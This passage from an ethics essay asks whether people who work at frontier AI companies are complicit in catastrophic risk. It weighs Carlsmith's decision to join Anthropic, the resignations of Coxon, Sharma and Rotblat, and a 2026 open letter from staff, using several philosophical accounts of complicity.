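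Her resignation might have a small effect. If it slows A by a day, the first dangerous system arrives a day later, because A is four months ahead and would still finish first. After about 120 such resignations, A's lead would be gone, and further resignations would delay nothing because B would finish first. But a day's delay is a small benefit compared with giving up a career, and A could eliminate the delay by replacing her quickly.

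Ruth also differs from a rival company in what she intends. Kutz's account bases complicity on intending to do one's part in a joint wrong. It fitted A, B and C badly because they are rivals, but it fits Ruth well. Her code is useful only with the chips and data her colleagues supply, and they all intend to produce one system. If releasing that system is reckless, Ruth is an accomplice in A's recklessness, however easily A could have replaced her.

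Employees can be complicit to very different degrees. On Lepora and Goodin's scale, Ruth contributes more centrally than the person who runs the payroll. Someone who joins A to make its system less dangerous is harder to judge.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Carlsmith wrote his November 2025 essay as he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He thinks the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He says everyone who works at Anthropic should face the fact that the company might cause this or play an important part in it. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like.

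Carlsmith thinks it could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company does more harm than good. He grants that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so anyone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. But an employee's own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm. As a made-up example, suppose a company with 5,000 employees raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and each employee accounts for an equal share. Joining would then add about 16,000 expected deaths, and the new employee's work would have to lower the risk by more than two in a million to make up for them, which a good safety researcher might manage. Equal shares are a simplification, since one more employee could change the risk by far more or far less than the average.

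Carlsmith acknowledges that a job can have good effects and still be wrong to take, and he doesn't try to settle the matter in general. He reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, including the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic. An intuition that one's acquaintances are doing nothing wrong is weak evidence, but he uses it only to argue that "the company does harm, so nobody should work there" is too quick, and that seems correct. For example, a doctor who treats the inmates of an unjust prison helps keep it running, but she may still be right to work there.

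Carlsmith also raises an objection to his particular job, writing instructions for AI systems. Most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He has some sympathy with this objection, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while obeying badly chosen instructions, and that he is unusually well suited to the work.

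He worries that his colleagues could narrow his views, that his shares could make him reluctant to propose anything costly, and that his presence could lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should. He and the company agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his own work there. He also intends to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value.

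### The charge of enabling

*The moral critic of the AI industry* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded to the essay with "Sellout" and called it "grade A cope". The article's writer had thought Carlsmith deserved some understanding, but began to wonder whether this was too forgiving.

Elmore later told the podcast host Liron Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic" (Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*). She compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, and doesn't trust anyone who is reluctant to stop the train first. She also suspects that many shareholders in the companies hope, at some level, that their side wins.

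This is unconvincing as a claim about sincerity. Carlsmith supports a global halt to superintelligence, and few employees have written so bluntly about the danger of their employer's product. The charge in the episode's title, that such people are enablers, is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on their motives. A well-behaved model is easier to sell, and the sales help pay for the next one. A respected critic on staff also reassures people who would otherwise be more worried.

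One commenter on Carlsmith's essay says it amounts to a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. The commenter complains that Carlsmith ignores an obvious alternative, campaigning for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside, but he isn't convinced that this is generally better than working for it from within, since he thinks leading companies can do much to promote restraint themselves.

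Carlsmith's alternatives matter in judging his decision to join Anthropic. Unlike Williams's George, who needed the chemistry job, Carlsmith already had a good one. If he had turned Anthropic down, it might have hired someone less worried about AI systems with bad goals, since he believes he worries about this much more than the typical person there. But he also has to consider what he could have done elsewhere in those years. He says that much of his uncertainty is about this but declines to give the details, so outsiders can't check the most important part of his reasoning.

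### Rotblat, Sharma and Coxon

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in 1944. In a 1985 essay, he recalled thinking the work was justified only because Germany might get a bomb first, and the Allies would then need one to deter Hitler. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave. The security services suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He let them believe he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

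The project went on without him, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Rotblat spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but his departure did nothing visible to stop the bomb. He had joined to forestall a more dangerous rival and left when that rival dropped out, which is what the lesser-evil argument requires of someone who relies on it. He thought that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

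Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned early in 2026 and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises as well as from AI. He had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the company. He hoped to study poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech". Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked the letter for its vagueness. The mockery was unkind but partly fair, because Sharma named no decision that Anthropic should reverse. Nobody needs to prove misconduct to resign for reasons of integrity, as he did, but readers could learn little from the letter about what was wrong.

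Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat (IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). He rejected the lesser-evil argument partly on the grounds that a private company has no right to make this choice for everyone.

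Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", and he feared what would happen as that pressure grew. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what researchers say in private.

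Coxon seems to have had two reasons for resigning, one after the other. At first he only wanted to leave: "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." IBTimes Australia reports that he later decided his resignation could be useful. The first reason would have held even if nobody had noticed he was gone, but the second depended on an audience. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an advertisement.

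Coxon may have hastened some of what followed his resignation, but the order of events doesn't show that he did, and no company stopped because of him. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says that a global reckoning "all started" with Coxon, but it also describes him as lighting a match to a pile of worrying developments. Before he resigned, Altman had said in July that the industry might have to pace itself, and Sanders had already called for regulation.

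Safety researchers can leave a company without giving up safety research, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR in late August. Like Coxon, he wrote that "we may not survive this", according to Hindustan Times.

### A letter from people who stayed

Signing the open letter of July 2026 let employees speak out without resigning. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly half worked at Anthropic. The signatories included Coxon, who resigned six weeks later, and Carlsmith and Hubinger, who had thought hard about why they should stay.

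In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers asked only for help in developing tools to set the pace of AI development. Gold (2026) overstated this request in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reporting that they wanted the government to slow development. As Zvi points out, people could sign without thinking it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the danger.

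This moderation helped the letter win support but made signing it a weaker act of dissent. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so most signers were hardly defying their employers. Zvi quotes rough figures showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening.

In a personal comment on the letter's page, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival requires coordination. The first claim is about what companies are willing to do. It doesn't imply that a company would achieve nothing by stopping, and a signer could accept it and still think her own employer ought to stop.

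The signers also didn't promise to do anything themselves. Several hundred employees who leave together are harder to replace than one engineer, as OpenAI's board discovered when most of the staff threatened to leave in 2023. Employees could make a conditional pledge of their own, for example to stop work on the next model once half of the pre-training team had signed. Such a pledge could make a difference even if no single resignation would, and nobody would have to give up a job alone.

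### Speaking out while staying

When Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He stayed, as did his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that people who develop AI take the possibility of extinction seriously and that senior people tend to have more doubts (Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*).

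On Kutz's account, if the company is doing wrong, speaking out does not remove an employee's complicity. An employee who warns the public but keeps working there still intends to do her part in the company's project. A safety researcher may say that her part belongs to a different project, making AI safe. Kutz would probably answer, as he answered Miriam, the pacifist in the weapons laboratory, that the researcher's daily work makes sense only because the company is building the system.

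Lepora and Goodin's formula gives a lower complicity score to an employee who stays but criticises the race, because she shares less of the company's purpose. But she would get the same reduction if she kept her criticism to herself. Speaking out does not change the term for her contribution, and her warning proves that she knew what she was contributing to. If the warning leads to a good law, that counts in her favour, as the lives Schindler saved count in his, but she still has to answer for her contribution.

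Gardner would ask why a researcher who stays is at the company. The arms dealer couldn't cite the sales he prevented in his defence, because he hadn't gone into business to prevent them. A researcher who joined to reduce the danger can cite the danger she prevents, whether or not she ever speaks in public. Bazargan-Forward's idea of authorising someone to act for you fits her badly, because she acts for the company rather than having it act for her. He would judge her mainly by what she causes.

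On Wieland's account, joining a group that is likely to do harm shows indifference to its victims. An employee's public warning is some evidence that she isn't indifferent. But if she works on making models more capable, she still adds to what causes the harm. If she works only on safety, she may add nothing to it, and then she has no reason of this kind to leave.

Speaking out matters most on the expressive accounts. Donohue's Benedict was complicit because he sat on a board, knew of a serious wrong and kept quiet. An employee who knows about the danger but doesn't help create it is in a similar position, and she can do what Benedict didn't and tell people. Ruth is more like Betsy, who lectures the bank robber while driving the getaway car. Ruth treats what she condemns as acceptable by continuing to train the model. Newport makes a related complaint about the companies in *Anthropic just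 threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, arguing that they could stop racing to build the kind of unsupervised agent that frightens people with almost no harm to their business.

A warning also does more to dissociate an employee from her company if it is aimed at the company. Signing a letter alongside the chief executive does little to distance her from it, especially if she signs anonymously. Hubinger rejected the claim that the danger is invented, but he defended Anthropic's efforts. Those positions are consistent if he thinks Anthropic is doing the right thing, in which case he has no wish to dissociate himself from it.

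Coxon asked whether his former colleagues should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He didn't say that they all had to resign. For someone in Benedict's position, calling for different conditions may be enough. An engineer who does the dangerous work herself would also have to stop doing it, by changing teams or by leaving. She would still be answerable for the work she had already done, as Coxon is for his three years of work on pre-training.
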